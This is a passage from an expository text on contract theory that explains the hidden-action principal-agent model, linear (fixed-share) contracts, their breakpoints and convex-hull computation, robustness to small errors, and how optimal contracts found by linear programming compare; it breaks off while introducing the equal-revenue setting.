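# Hidden actions and linear contracts: how the agent's best response shapes the principal's utility

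## The hidden-action model and the linear contract

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how people with different interests make agreements, and in particular how one of them can use payment to influence what the other does. In its central model, a principal (she) offers a contract to an agent (he), who does the work and bears its cost, while she receives the reward it brings in. She sees only the outcome, which depends partly on chance, so his choice is a hidden action. Because the benefit of his effort goes to her, he will tend to do too little unless the contract gives him a reason to do more. Economists call this incentive problem moral hazard.

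*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) introduces the model with the standard example of a salesperson on commission. The firm can count his orders but cannot observe his effort, and a bad month does not prove that he was idle, since hard-working salespeople have bad months too. The firm therefore ties his pay to his orders in the hope of influencing his effort. A car insurer has a similar problem with a driver who decides where to park.

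### The order of moves

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, sets out the timing in four steps:

1. The principal offers a contract, which fixes a payment for every outcome that could occur.
2. The agent, who knows the contract, chooses an action.
3. Chance produces an outcome, with probabilities that depend on the action.
4. The principal receives the reward and pays the agent the amount that the contract attaches to that outcome.

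In the basic model, the agent's action is "hidden" only in the sense that the principal cannot make his payment depend on it. She knows every action open to him, what each one costs him and which outcomes it tends to produce, so she can forecast what he will do under any contract, as Holmström points out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The Nobel committee's background paper, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), adds that the same difficulty can arise even when she sees the action, because it may be hard to describe in advance or a court may be unable to verify it.

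### Costs, rewards and utilities

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, write the model down as follows. The agent has n possible actions, and action i costs him cᵢ ≥ 0. There are m possible outcomes, and outcome j brings the principal a reward rⱼ ≥ 0. Action i leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. The expected reward of action i is the average over outcomes:

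Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ rⱼ

A contract is a list of payments t₁, …, tₘ, one for each outcome. Under a given contract, action i earns the agent an expected payment of

Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ

The agent's expected utility from action i is Tᵢ − cᵢ, and the principal's is Rᵢ − Tᵢ. The payment cancels in their sum, leaving Rᵢ − cᵢ, the welfare of the action. A contract therefore determines both the amount of welfare, through the action the agent picks, and how the two divide it.

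For example, suppose a sale is worth 100 to the firm, and the salesperson makes either one sale or none in a given week. He can stay at his desk, which costs him nothing, or visit customers, which costs him the equivalent of 20.

| Action | Cost c | Chance of a sale | Expected reward R | Welfare R − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at desk | 0 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Visit customers | 20 | 60% | 60 | 40 |

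On a flat wage he stays at his desk, because his pay is the same either way and visiting costs him 20. If the firm could see the visits, it would pay him 20 for making them and nothing otherwise, and keep the remaining 40. Since it sees only sales, it has to pay him more for a sale than for no sale. Visiting raises the chance of a sale by 40 percentage points, so the gap between the two payments must be at least 50 for the increase in his expected pay to cover his cost of 20. The cheapest way to create that gap without asking him for money is to pay 50 for a sale and 0 for none. He then earns 30 on average and spends 20, which leaves him 10, and the firm keeps 60 − 30 = 30. The firm is 10 worse off than if it could see the visits, and the salesperson is 10 better off.

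### What each assumption does

That calculation relied on four assumptions. The first is that both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages, so a 60% chance of 50 is worth exactly 30 to the agent. Payments drop out of the total because a unit of expected pay is worth as much to the agent as it costs the principal. A risk-averse agent would want something extra for accepting uncertain pay, a complication that arises in the case of the shared crop.

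One of the actions, sitting at his desk, has zero cost for the salesperson. Because no payment is negative, he can accept the contract, take that action, and end up with at least zero utility, so he never has a reason to refuse. Without a zero-cost action, the model would need a separate condition that the contract leaves him at least as well off as he would be elsewhere, as in Holmström's original version.

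By convention, when the salesperson is indifferent between two actions, he picks the one the principal prefers. At a bonus of exactly 50 he gets 10 from either action, so he visits. The convention stands in for a very small overpayment, since a bonus of 51 would make him strictly prefer visiting and cost the firm only 0.6 more on average. Without the convention there would be no best contract, because the firm could always do better by slightly lowering any bonus above 50.

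The last assumption, limited liability, is the most important. It means that money goes only from principal to agent, so every tⱼ is at least zero. Without it, the firm could charge the salesperson 39 up front and let him keep the full value of any sale this week. He would accept and visit customers, because he would get the whole expected 60 at a cost of 20 and still be ahead by 1 after the fee. The firm would get 39 out of a possible 40 without observing anything. Dütting et al. (2018) describe this as selling the project to the agent at a price just below the highest welfare he can generate. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls it a franchise contract and notes that it requires an agent with enough money to pay the fee.

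That proviso is the problem, because in four weeks out of ten the salesperson would make no sale and lose 39, on top of the effort he had put in. Someone with savings and a tolerance for risk might accept, but, as Dütting and colleagues remark, salespeople do not typically buy the company from its owner. Limited liability rules out this deal, so the firm is back to 30.

There are two standard ways to keep moral hazard in the model. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, observed that a risk-neutral agent poses no moral hazard problem, so he assumed a risk-averse agent, who will not take over the whole gamble for anything close to its average value. Sappington (1983), in *Limited Liability Contracts*, kept the agent risk-neutral but capped the penalty the principal could impose on him, which changes her best strategy. Most of the cases that follow use a penalty cap, which keeps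 the arithmetic to averages and is arguably more realistic for a salesperson with little savings.

### Paying a fixed share

A linear contract pays the agent the same fraction α of whatever reward occurs, with α between 0 and 1. In symbols, tⱼ = αrⱼ for every outcome j. The expected payment for an action is then α times its expected reward, so the agent gets

αR − c

and the principal gets

(1 − α)R

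In the sales example, a bonus of 50 on a sale worth 100 is a linear contract with α = ½.

Each action enters these two formulas only through R and c. With a bonus for hitting a target, the probability of each outcome matters, because the agent will consider how likely each action is to reach the target. Under a linear contract, two actions with the same cost and average reward are interchangeable for both parties, even if their rewards are distributed differently. The principal therefore needs to know less, and the cases in the coming sections can describe an action with just two numbers.

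At α = 0 the agent has no reason to take a costly action. At α = 1 he receives the whole reward and bears the whole cost, so he chooses the action with the highest welfare, but the principal is left with nothing. In between, raising α gives the expected reward more weight relative to the cost in his decision. This may move him to a more productive action, which helps her, but it also shrinks her share of whatever he produces. His choice changes only at certain values of α, called breakpoints (here there is one, at ½), so raising α without crossing a breakpoint only costs her money.

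Economists often use "linear" more loosely, to mean a share plus a fixed sum. In this model, a salary paid on top of the share does not change which action is best for the agent, so it only adds to the principal's costs. A negative fixed sum, like the franchise fee (α = 1 with 39 deducted), violates limited liability.

Common examples of linear contracts are sales commissions, sharecropping and revenue-sharing agreements. Holmström notes that most employees are on fixed pay and that firms use performance pay rather sparingly, so Dütting and colleagues' description of linear contracts as the most ubiquitous form of contract in practice needs some qualification. Among contracts that do reward performance, though, linear contracts are very popular, and textbook theory has had trouble explaining why. The theoretically optimal contract tends to be a complicated schedule that depends on the exact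 probabilities. It can even pay less for a better outcome, which would give a salesperson a reason to hide or cancel orders.

Linear contracts are surely popular partly because a percentage is easy to understand and more reward always means more pay. Holmström adds that they remove the incentive to shift sales between months. A salesperson with a bonus for reaching a monthly target gains by pushing orders into next month once he has reached the target or has no hope of reaching it. Under a linear contract, the next sale earns him the same amount whatever he has sold so far, so he gains nothing by moving orders. Holmström and Milgrom (1987) formalized this argument in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. Their agent sells one unit or none in each period and can adjust his effort as he sees his results. They proved that if he has a particular kind of risk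 aversion (exponential utility), the best contract is linear in total sales. They suspected that linear rules were popular mainly because they were robust in a broader sense, but admitted that their model did not make the point as well as they would have liked. Carroll pursued this idea by modeling a principal who does not know everything the agent can do.

Evidence also suggests that people respond to this sort of pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Edward Lazear's study of a car-glass company that switched from fixed wages to piece rates, a set payment for each unit of output. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the average worker's response to the incentive, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. In a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, the same switch raised productivity by more than 20%.

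A fixed share does not protect against every kind of gaming. In the model, the reward that both sides observe is what the principal cares about. If the reward is only a proxy for that, the agent may find a way to raise it without benefiting the principal, and a larger share then makes the problem worse. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

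### Where the theory came from

Adam Smith doubted in 1776 that the directors of a company would watch over other people's money as carefully as their own. Kenneth Arrow brought such problems into modern economics in the 1960s, and several economists wrote formal models around 1970. The version used today owes a good deal to James Mirrlees, who proposed in the mid-1970s treating the agent as choosing a probability distribution over outcomes. The tables of probabilities in later work come from this idea, in which an action is defined by its cost and the probability of each outcome.

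Holmström (1979) built on Mirrlees's formulation and showed that any additional signal of the agent's action is worth including in the contract, however noisy. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) dealt with a technical weakness in the earlier work. Most authors had replaced the agent's choice of a best action with the weaker condition that a small change in effort would not help him, and Mirrlees had shown that this shortcut generally fails. Grossman and Hart instead found the cheapest way to get the agent to choose each action, so that the principal could compare the results. The method suits a finite list of actions, and computer scientists still use a version of it to compute optimal contracts.

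Computer scientists came to the subject late. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a history of the wider field, traces the computational branch to the model of combinatorial agency, in which a principal has to motivate a whole team. Moshe Babaioff, Michal Feldman, Noam Nisan and Eyal Winter first presented the model in 2006 and published the full version in 2012. In 2014 Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan studied a principal on a crowdsourcing site who learns which contract to offer by trying out contracts on one worker after another. *Contract Theory*, a conference tutorial by Dütting and Talgam-Cohen (2019), gave two reasons for the growing interest: much of the work that contracts govern was moving to online marketplaces, and economists had concentrated on optimal contracts with little regard for how complex they were or how hard they were to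 compute. The field had its own name by 2024, when Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen published a longer survey, *Algorithmic Contract Theory*.

In a 2018 paper on simple contracts, Dütting and colleagues studied how much a principal loses by offering a plain percentage instead of a more elaborate contract that would pay her more. For each action, they plotted the agent's utility αR − c against the share α, which gives one straight line per action. At each share, the agent chooses the action whose line is highest.

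## One agent with three possible actions

In their 2026 introduction to the subject, Dütting and colleagues give an example in which the agent has three actions, which could stand for no effort, some effort and a lot of effort. The principal receives a reward of 0, 1 or 7.

| Action | Cost c | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Expected reward R | Welfare R − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
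| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 |

If the reward is 0, the principal knows that the agent chose action 1, since only that action can produce it. After a reward of 1 or 7, she can't tell whether he chose action 2 or action 3, because both can produce either reward. If she could see his action, she would pay him 2 for action 3 and keep the remaining 4 on average.

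### The agent's lines and their upper envelope

Under a share α, the agent's utility is 0 from action 1, 4α − 1 from action 2 and 6α − 2 from action 3. Plotted against α, each utility is a straight line that starts at minus the action's cost, has a slope equal to the action's expected reward, and reaches the action's welfare at α = 1. The line for action 1 stays at 0, the line for action 2 rises from −1 to 3, and the line for action 3 rises from −2 to 4.

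Following the highest line, his best response, from left to right traces the upper envelope: along the axis at first, then up action 2's line, then up the steeper line of action 3. His choice changes at the two corners. To find a corner, set the utilities of two actions a and b equal,

αR_b − c_b = αR_a − c_a

and solve for the share:

α = (c_b − c_a) / (R_b − R_a)

Each breakpoint is the extra cost of the more productive action divided by the extra expected reward. Going from action 1 to action 2 costs 1 more and brings in 4 more, so the breakpoint is 1/4. Going from action 2 to action 3 costs 1 more and brings in 2 more, so the breakpoint is 1/2. The fraction is easy to invert. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) inverts it in the text but prints it correctly in a nearby algorithm. In this example, the inverted version would give 4 and 2, which are too large to be shares of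 the reward.

The lines of actions 1 and 3 also cross, at a share of 2/6 = 1/3, but the agent's best response doesn't change there. Both actions give him 0 at that share while action 2 gives him 1/3, so the crossing lies below the envelope. The formula gives the share at which he is indifferent between two actions, but he may prefer a third action to both.

### The principal's curve

The principal's expected utility, (1 − α)R, comes in three pieces:

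- 0, for shares below 1/4
- 4(1 − α), for shares from 1/4 up to but not including 1/2
- 6(1 − α), for shares from 1/2 to 1

A few values along the way:

| Share α | Agent's utility from action 1 | From action 2 | From action 3 | He chooses | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2 | 2.40 |
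| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 2.50 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

At 1/4 her utility leaps from 0 to 3. It then slides towards 2 as the share approaches 1/2, leaps back to 3, and slides all the way down to 0. Her best result from any linear contract is 3, and she can have it at either breakpoint. (A contract that is not linear can earn her 3.5 here.)

The principal is indifferent between the two shares, but the agent gets 0 at a share of 1/4 and 1 at a share of 1/2. Nothing in the model makes her choose 1/2, because the usual convention about ties applies only to his choice between actions.

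The principal's utility is the same at both peaks. As the agent's share rises from 1/4 to 1/2, he keeps choosing action 2, so the increase only moves money from the principal to him. The expected reward is 4, so she loses a quarter of that, which is 1. At 1/2 he switches to action 3, and welfare rises from 3 to 4. He is indifferent between the two actions at that share, so the whole gain of 1 goes to her and offsets her loss.

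That is a coincidence of the numbers. If action 3 cost 1.9, its breakpoint would be 0.45 and she would earn 3.3 there, so she would want high effort. If it cost 2.1, the breakpoint would be 0.55 and she would earn only 2.7, so she would offer 1/4 instead, even though action 3's welfare of 3.9 would still exceed action 2's welfare of 3. To get the extra 0.9, she would have to give the agent a larger share of the whole reward, including the part he already produces for a smaller share.

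### Why the curve always has this shape

None of this depends on having three actions or on these particular numbers. Take any list of actions and any two shares α < β, and suppose that the agent chooses action a at α and action b at β. Since each choice is a best response,

αR_a − c_a ≥ αR_b − c_b

βR_b − c_b ≥ βR_a − c_a

Add the two inequalities. The costs cancel, leaving

(β − α)(R_b − R_a) ≥ 0

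and since β is larger than α, R_b is at least R_a. A higher share never leads him to an action with a lower expected reward.

The same two inequalities also bound the change in cost. The first rearranges to c_b − c_a ≥ α(R_b − R_a), which is at least zero, so the cost never falls. The second rearranges to c_b − c_a ≤ β(R_b − R_a). Since β is at most 1, the extra cost is no more than the extra reward, so welfare does not fall.

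The welfare result depends on capping the agent's share of the reward at 1. Suppose there were also an action with an expected reward of 7 and a cost of 3.5. Its breakpoint with action 3 is 1.5, so an agent whose share rose above 1.5 would switch to it, and welfare would drop from 4 to 3.5. The agent never switches if his share is at most 1.

The shares at which the agent chooses a given action form a single interval. If he chooses an action at two different shares, then whatever he chooses at any share in between must have the same expected reward and cost, so it is either the same action or one that is equivalent under a linear contract. With n actions there are therefore at most n intervals and n − 1 breakpoints, even though n lines can cross at up to n(n − 1)/2 points.

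An agent with few actions thus has few breakpoints, though one who can combine tasks may have exponentially many. *Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (2024) applies the same geometry to an agent who chooses a strategy for a series of actions, since each strategy also has an expected reward and an expected cost. In its version with independent actions, the number of breakpoints grows no faster than n²m, for n actions and m outcomes.

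Inside an interval the chosen action stays the same, so the principal's utility (1 − α)R falls in a straight line with slope −R. The segments get steeper from left to right, because the more productive the action, the more a point of share is worth. At a breakpoint β, where the agent moves from action a to action b, her utility goes from (1 − β)R_a to (1 − β)R_b. This is a jump of

(1 − β)(R_b − R_a)

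which is positive whenever β is below 1. It also equals the increase in welfare exactly, because β(R_b − R_a) is the extra cost. In the example the jumps are 3 and 1, and welfare goes from 0 to 3 to 4.

*Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) describes the principal's utility as the product of a decreasing line, 1 − α, and an increasing step function. Here the step function takes the values 0, 4 and 6. The principal's utility jumps up wherever the step function does, and it declines as α increases along each step above 0.

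At any share strictly inside an interval, the principal could offer a little less and get the same action, so she should lower the share to the interval's left endpoint. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) describes this endpoint as the smallest share that induces the action. The best share overall must therefore be one of these left endpoints.

The optimal share is either a breakpoint or 0, where the first interval begins. Papers in this area often shorten this to "the optimal contract is a critical value", critical value being another name for a breakpoint, as *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (2026) does. A share of 0 is not a breakpoint, but it can be optimal when the agent's free action already produces something. The salesperson, for example, brings in 20 a week without leaving his desk. If visiting customers cost him 30 instead of 20, the breakpoint would be 30/40 and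 the firm would keep a quarter of 60, or 15. It would do better to pay no commission and keep the 20. In the three-action example the free action earns nothing, so this exception does not arise.

Similarly, according to *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* (2023), the principal's utility for contracts in general is linear within each region of contracts that lead the agent to the same action, it can jump at the border between regions, and the best contract lies on a border. When the principal chooses only a single share, the borders are points on a line.

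### An action that no share can induce

We now add a fourth action, with an expected reward of 5 and a cost of 1.9. Its welfare is 3.1, slightly above action 2's 3. Its reward and cost are both between those of actions 2 and 3, so one might expect the agent to switch to it at a share of around 1/2.

The agent never chooses action 4. He prefers it to action 2 only if 5α − 1.9 is at least 4α − 1, which requires a share of at least 0.9. He prefers it to action 3 only if 5α − 1.9 is at least 6α − 2, which requires a share of at most 0.1. No share meets both conditions. At a share of 1/2, for instance, action 4 would give him 0.6, while actions 2 and 3 would each give him 1.

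The reason is easiest to see if he flips a coin between actions 2 and 3. On average, the coin flip produces a reward of 5, the same as action 4, at a cost of 1.5, so under any linear contract it gives him 0.4 more than action 4. At every share, the better of the two actions is at least as good for him as their average, so he can beat action 4 without the coin.

A second picture shows the general case. Each action is a point, with expected reward on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis. The points here are (0, 0), (4, 1), (5, 1.9) and (6, 2). A string pulled tight underneath them, from the leftmost to the rightmost, follows their lower convex hull. It runs straight from (0, 0) to (4, 1) and then straight to (6, 2). It passes below action 4, which has a cost of 1.9, because the string's height at a reward of 5 is only 1.5.

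The string shows which action the agent chooses at each share α. Two points give him the same utility if they lie on a line of slope α, and lower lines give him more utility. If we slide a line of slope α down until it is about to lose contact with the points, the last point it touches is his best response, which is always a corner of the string. A higher share makes the line steeper, so it ends up touching a corner further to the right. When the line has the same slope as a stretch of the string, it touches the whole stretch, and the agent is indifferent between the actions at the two ends. The breakpoints are therefore the slopes of the string, 1/4 and 1/2.

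Action 4 would need a cost below 1.5 to become a corner. At exactly 1.5, its line would pass through the point where the lines of actions 2 and 3 cross. The agent would be indifferent among all three at a share of 1/2 and would pick action 3, which the principal likes best. At a cost of 1.4, the agent chooses action 4 for shares from 0.4 to 0.6. The principal can earn 3 from it at a share of 0.4, which is no better than before. At a share of 1/2, her utility falls from 3 to 2.5 because the agent now prefers action 4 to high effort. An extra action for the agent can therefore lower the principal's utility at a given share, which is a problem if she does not know every action open to him.

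The second picture also helps to distinguish actions that a linear contract cannot induce from actions that no contract can induce. Dütting and colleagues restate a 1991 result by Hermalin and Katz that some contract can induce an action unless a mixture of the other actions gives every outcome the same probability at a lower cost. To rule out a linear contract, the lower-cost mixture only has to match the action's average reward, which is much easier.

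Suppose that action 4 leads to a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 and 7 with probability 2/3. The coin flip between actions 2 and 3 gives the same probabilities, so the principal cannot get the agent to choose action 4, which costs him 1.9. If action 4 instead always yields a reward of 5, she can pay 1.9 when the reward is 5 and nothing otherwise. Actions 2 and 3 would then cost him something and earn him nothing, so he would choose action 4 (he is indifferent between that and doing nothing) and she would keep 3.1. A linear contract treats the two cases the same because the expected reward of action 4 is 5 in both.

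### Finding the best share

The string turns into a short procedure for a principal who has a list of actions.

1. Sort the actions by expected reward. Drop any action for which another one brings in at least as much at no greater cost (of two identical actions, keep one). What remains starts with a free action, and the costs rise along with the rewards.
2. Build the hull from left to right. Add the actions one by one, and each time compute the slope from the last action kept to the new one. If that slope is no larger than the slope before it, drop the last action kept and check again.
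3. Discard any stretch with a slope above 1, since no share that large is worth offering.
4. Work out (1 − α)R at each remaining breakpoint, and also at a share of 0 with the free action. Offer the share that gives the largest result.

With the four actions above, the slope is 1/4 from action 1 to action 2 and 0.9 from action 2 to action 4. The slope from action 4 to action 3 is only 0.1, so action 4 is dropped. The slope from action 2 to action 3 is 1/2, which is larger than 1/4, so action 2 is kept. The principal then compares a utility of 0 at a share of 0, 3 at a share of 1/4, and 3 at a share of 1/2.

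The 2018 paper by Dütting and colleagues gives another example, with three actions that have deterministic rewards of 1, 3 and 6 and costs of 0, 1 and 2. The extra cost per unit of extra reward is 1/2 from the first action to the second and 1/3 from the second to the third, so the agent never chooses the middle action, although its welfare is twice that of the first. The only breakpoint is at a share of 2/5, where the agent switches from the first action to the third. The principal gets 1 if she pays nothing and 3.6 at a share of 2/5.

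The method needs little computation. Sorting n actions takes on the order of n log n steps, and each action then enters the list once and leaves it at most once. By comparison, the standard way to compute the best contract, linear or not, solves a separate linear program for each action.

Sometimes the principal cannot write out the list but can still work out what the agent would do at any given share. Feldman describes a recursive method for this case, which Eisner and Severance published in 1976 for other purposes. The method compares the agent's actions at the two ends of a range of shares. If they are the same, the range contains no breakpoint. If they differ, the method finds the share at which those two actions would tie and checks what the agent would do there. If he picks the action from the upper end, that share is the only breakpoint in the range. If he picks something else, the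 method splits the range at that share and repeats on both parts.

In the three-action example, the agent picks action 1 at a share of 0 and action 3 at a share of 1. These two actions tie at 1/3, so the method asks there next. He picks action 2, so 1/3 is not a breakpoint, and the method splits the range at that point. Below 1/3, actions 1 and 2 tie at 1/4, where he picks action 2, so 1/4 is a breakpoint. Above 1/3, actions 2 and 3 tie at 1/2, where he picks action 3, so 1/2 is the other breakpoint. This takes five questions, and in general the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of breakpoints.

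### Too high and too low

Both of the principal's best shares sit right at the edge of a drop. These are her results if she misses by one percentage point in either direction:

| Share α | He chooses | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.26 | 2 | 2.96 |
| 0.49 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.51 | 3 | 2.94 |

Setting the agent's share one percentage point above a breakpoint lowers the principal's utility by a few hundredths, while setting it one point below lowers it by about 1 at the upper breakpoint and eliminates it at the lower one.

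The first half of this holds in general because of the monotonicity result. If the principal raises the share from α to α + ε, the agent's new action brings in at least as much as the old action a did, so she gets at least (1 − α − ε)R_a and loses at most εR_a. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the loss from overshooting by ε is at most ε. Functions with this property are called one-sided Lipschitz, and *Optimal No-Regret Learning for One-Sided Lipschitz Functions* studies how to find their highest point.

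There is no matching bound when the share is too low, because the principal then loses the entire jump in her utility, however small the shortfall. She gets 0 at a share of 0.2499, just as she does at 0.01.

A small mistake about the agent hurts the principal as much as a small mistake in the share. Suppose she offers a share of 1/4, believing that action 2 costs the agent 1, when it really costs 1.01. His utility from action 2 is then −0.01, so he does nothing, and she gets 0 instead of the 3 she expected. The same thing happens if she thinks the action's expected reward is 4 and it is really 3.99.

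At a share of 1/2, the principal still gets 2 if action 3 turns out to cost 2.01, because the agent falls back on action 2. But she also drops to 2 if action 2 costs slightly less than she thought, say 0.99, because the agent then prefers it to action 3. She therefore loses when the agent becomes slightly better at moderate effort, which would not hurt her at a share of 1/4.

The principal gets 3 at a share of 1/4 only if the agent, who is indifferent there between doing nothing and working, chooses to work. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) compares this rule, best tie-breaking, with worst tie-breaking, under which an indifferent agent picks the action that is worst for the principal. Worst tie-breaking changes her utility only at the two breakpoints, where she gets 0 at a share of 1/4 and 2 at a share of 1/2. A share of 1/4 + ε still earns her 3 − 4ε for small ε > 0, so she can get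 as close to 3 as she likes without reaching it.

The convention therefore barely changes how much the principal can earn, but offering exactly the "optimal" share is risky. At that share, she would lose everything if the agent were even slightly reluctant, so it is safer to round the share up.

Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, study an agent who may choose any action whose utility is less than δ below his best, and assume he chooses whichever of these is worst for the principal. He might misread the contract or miscalculate, or she might have his costs slightly wrong. To guard against such choices, the principal has to make the action she wants at least δ better for him than any less productive one.

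With δ = 0.1 in the three-action example, a principal who wants the agent to take action 2 needs 4α − 1 to be at least 0.1. The smallest share that achieves this is 0.275, which leaves her 2.9. The same share still works if the action's cost turns out to be as high as 1.1.

The same trick of adding two inequalities gives a guarantee for any list of actions. Suppose the agent's best response at α is action a, and the principal offers α + ε instead. The careless agent picks some action b that is less than δ short of his best. Then

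(α + ε)R_b − c_b > (α + ε)R_a − c_a − δ

αR_a − c_a ≥ αR_b − c_b

and adding them gives R_b > R_a − δ/ε. A bigger margin ε limits how much expected reward his carelessness can cost her, but she pays for the margin whether or not he is careless. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a margin of √δ balances the two and keeps her total loss to at most 2√δ − δ.

Bacchiocchi and Gan give the same bound for contracts of every form. Their method moves the payments part of the way towards the principal's rewards, which for a linear contract means raising the agent's share. The bound is close to exact for some cases with a very large number of actions, but it is very loose with three well-separated actions. For δ = 0.1, it allows a loss of about 1.6 here, while the actual loss is 0.1.

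The margin also breaks the tie between the two peaks. To be sure of action 3, the principal needs 6α − 2 to exceed 4α − 1 by 0.1, which takes a share of 0.55 and leaves her 2.7. Action 3 adds only 2 to the reward over action 2, while action 2 adds 4 over action 1, so each point of share widens the gap in the agent's utility half as much. Each point also costs her more, because she gives away part of 6 instead of part of 4. A principal who wants to be safe against small errors should therefore prefer a share of 0.275 to one of 0.55. If she won't pay for any margin, 1/2 is the safer peak, because she still gets 2 if the agent chooses action 2 there.

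## A case where a fixed share earns far less than the best contract

In the three-action example, the principal can earn at most 3 from a fixed share, but 3.5 from another kind of contract. She can find that contract with Grossman and Hart's method, by finding the cheapest contract that induces each action and comparing them.

### One linear program per action

For a given action i, the cheapest contract solves a linear program: it minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Here the unknowns are the m payments. The principal minimizes her expected payment

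Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼ tⱼ − cₖ, for every other action k

tⱼ ≥ 0, for every outcome j

The inequalities over k make action i a best response, and limited liability requires that no payment be negative. If no payments satisfy all the constraints, no contract can induce action i. The principal solves n such programs, each with m unknowns and n − 1 comparisons between actions.

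In the three-action example, let x be the payment after a reward of 1 and y the payment after a reward of 7. A payment after a reward of 0 would only encourage the agent to do nothing, so she sets it to zero. He prefers action 3 to action 2 if

x/6 + 5y/6 − 2 ≥ x/2 + y/2 − 1

which simplifies to y ≥ x + 3. He prefers action 3 to doing nothing if x + 5y ≥ 12. The cheapest solution is x = 0 and y = 3. Her expected payment is then 2.5, so she keeps 3.5 and he gets 0.5.

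To induce action 2, moderate effort, the principal has to pay at least its cost of 1. Paying 2 after a reward of 1 and nothing otherwise averages exactly 1 and leaves her 3. A share of 1/4 does just as well, so the restriction to a fixed share doesn't reduce her utility if she wants moderate effort. To induce high effort, she has to offer a share of 1/2, which pays 0.5 after a reward of 1 and 3.5 after a reward of 7. That averages 3, compared with 2.5 under the best contract without the restriction.

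A reward of 1 is three times as likely after moderate effort as after high effort, so the 0.5 payment for it makes moderate effort more attractive, and the principal has to raise the top payment by the same amount to compensate. Suppose an agent has two costly actions and a free action that always gives a zero reward, and the costly actions never give a zero reward. Dütting and colleagues prove in their 2024 survey that the principal then needs to pay for only one outcome, the one whose probability under the action she wants is highest relative to its probability under the other costly action. With n actions, she never needs more than n − 1 positive payments, however many outcomes there are.

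The programs become unmanageable when there are many outcomes. *The Complexity of Contracts* considers an agent who sells a company's products, where every set of products he might sell is a separate outcome. With 30 products, the company would have to choose more than a billion payments. If the agent also has many actions, even getting within a constant factor of the best contract is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Finding the best fixed share avoids this problem because it requires only the expected reward of each action, which here is a sum of 30 terms.

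### Payments that fall as results improve

A contract that pays for evidence of effort can pay less for a better result. In one example from the 2024 survey, a salesperson sells nothing if he makes no effort. If he makes an effort that costs him 1, he sells 3 or 12 units, and if he makes an effort that costs him 2, he sells 9 or 12. The chance of selling 12 is 2/3 in both cases. If each unit is worth 1 to the principal, her best contract pays 6 for exactly 9 units and nothing otherwise, even for 12 units. Paying for 12 units would not favor the greater effort, because both levels of effort are equally likely to produce 12, while only the greater effort can produce 9. The principal keeps 9 on average under this contract, compared with 8 under the best fixed share.

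Dütting and colleagues give a larger example in their 2018 paper, with six possible rewards and four actions:

| | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.50 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 4.99 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 5.09 |
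| **Best payment** | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | | |

The contract in the table pays the agent 3.93 for a reward of 5, about half that for 5.1, and nothing for 5.2. The principal wants him to take action 3, because action 4 costs 0.2 more and brings in only 0.1 more. Only action 4 can produce 5.2, so paying for that reward would encourage him to choose it. These payments make him indifferent among all four actions, and the principal keeps 2.95. The best fixed share is zero, which leaves her 2.01 from his free action. The smallest share that gets him to work, about 0.67, leaves her only 1.63.

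*The Complexity of Contracts* explains such schedules by the fact that a reward is both the value the parties divide and a signal of what the agent did. The best contract depends heavily on the signal, so it is sensitive to the exact probabilities. Suppose the salesperson's 9 units became 8 or 10, with equal chances. The average would be the same, so any fixed share would lead to the same action and utilities. But the contract that pays only for exactly 9 units would pay nothing, so he would stop working and the principal would get 0 instead of 9.

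### A family in which every breakpoint earns the same

In the examples so far, a fixed share loses between a tenth and a third of what the best contract earns. To find out how bad the loss can get, Dütting and colleagues constructed a family of cases now called the equal-revenue setting. It has a small parameter ε, and action i has

Rᵢ = 1/εⁱ⁻¹

cᵢ = Rᵢ − i + ε(i − 1)

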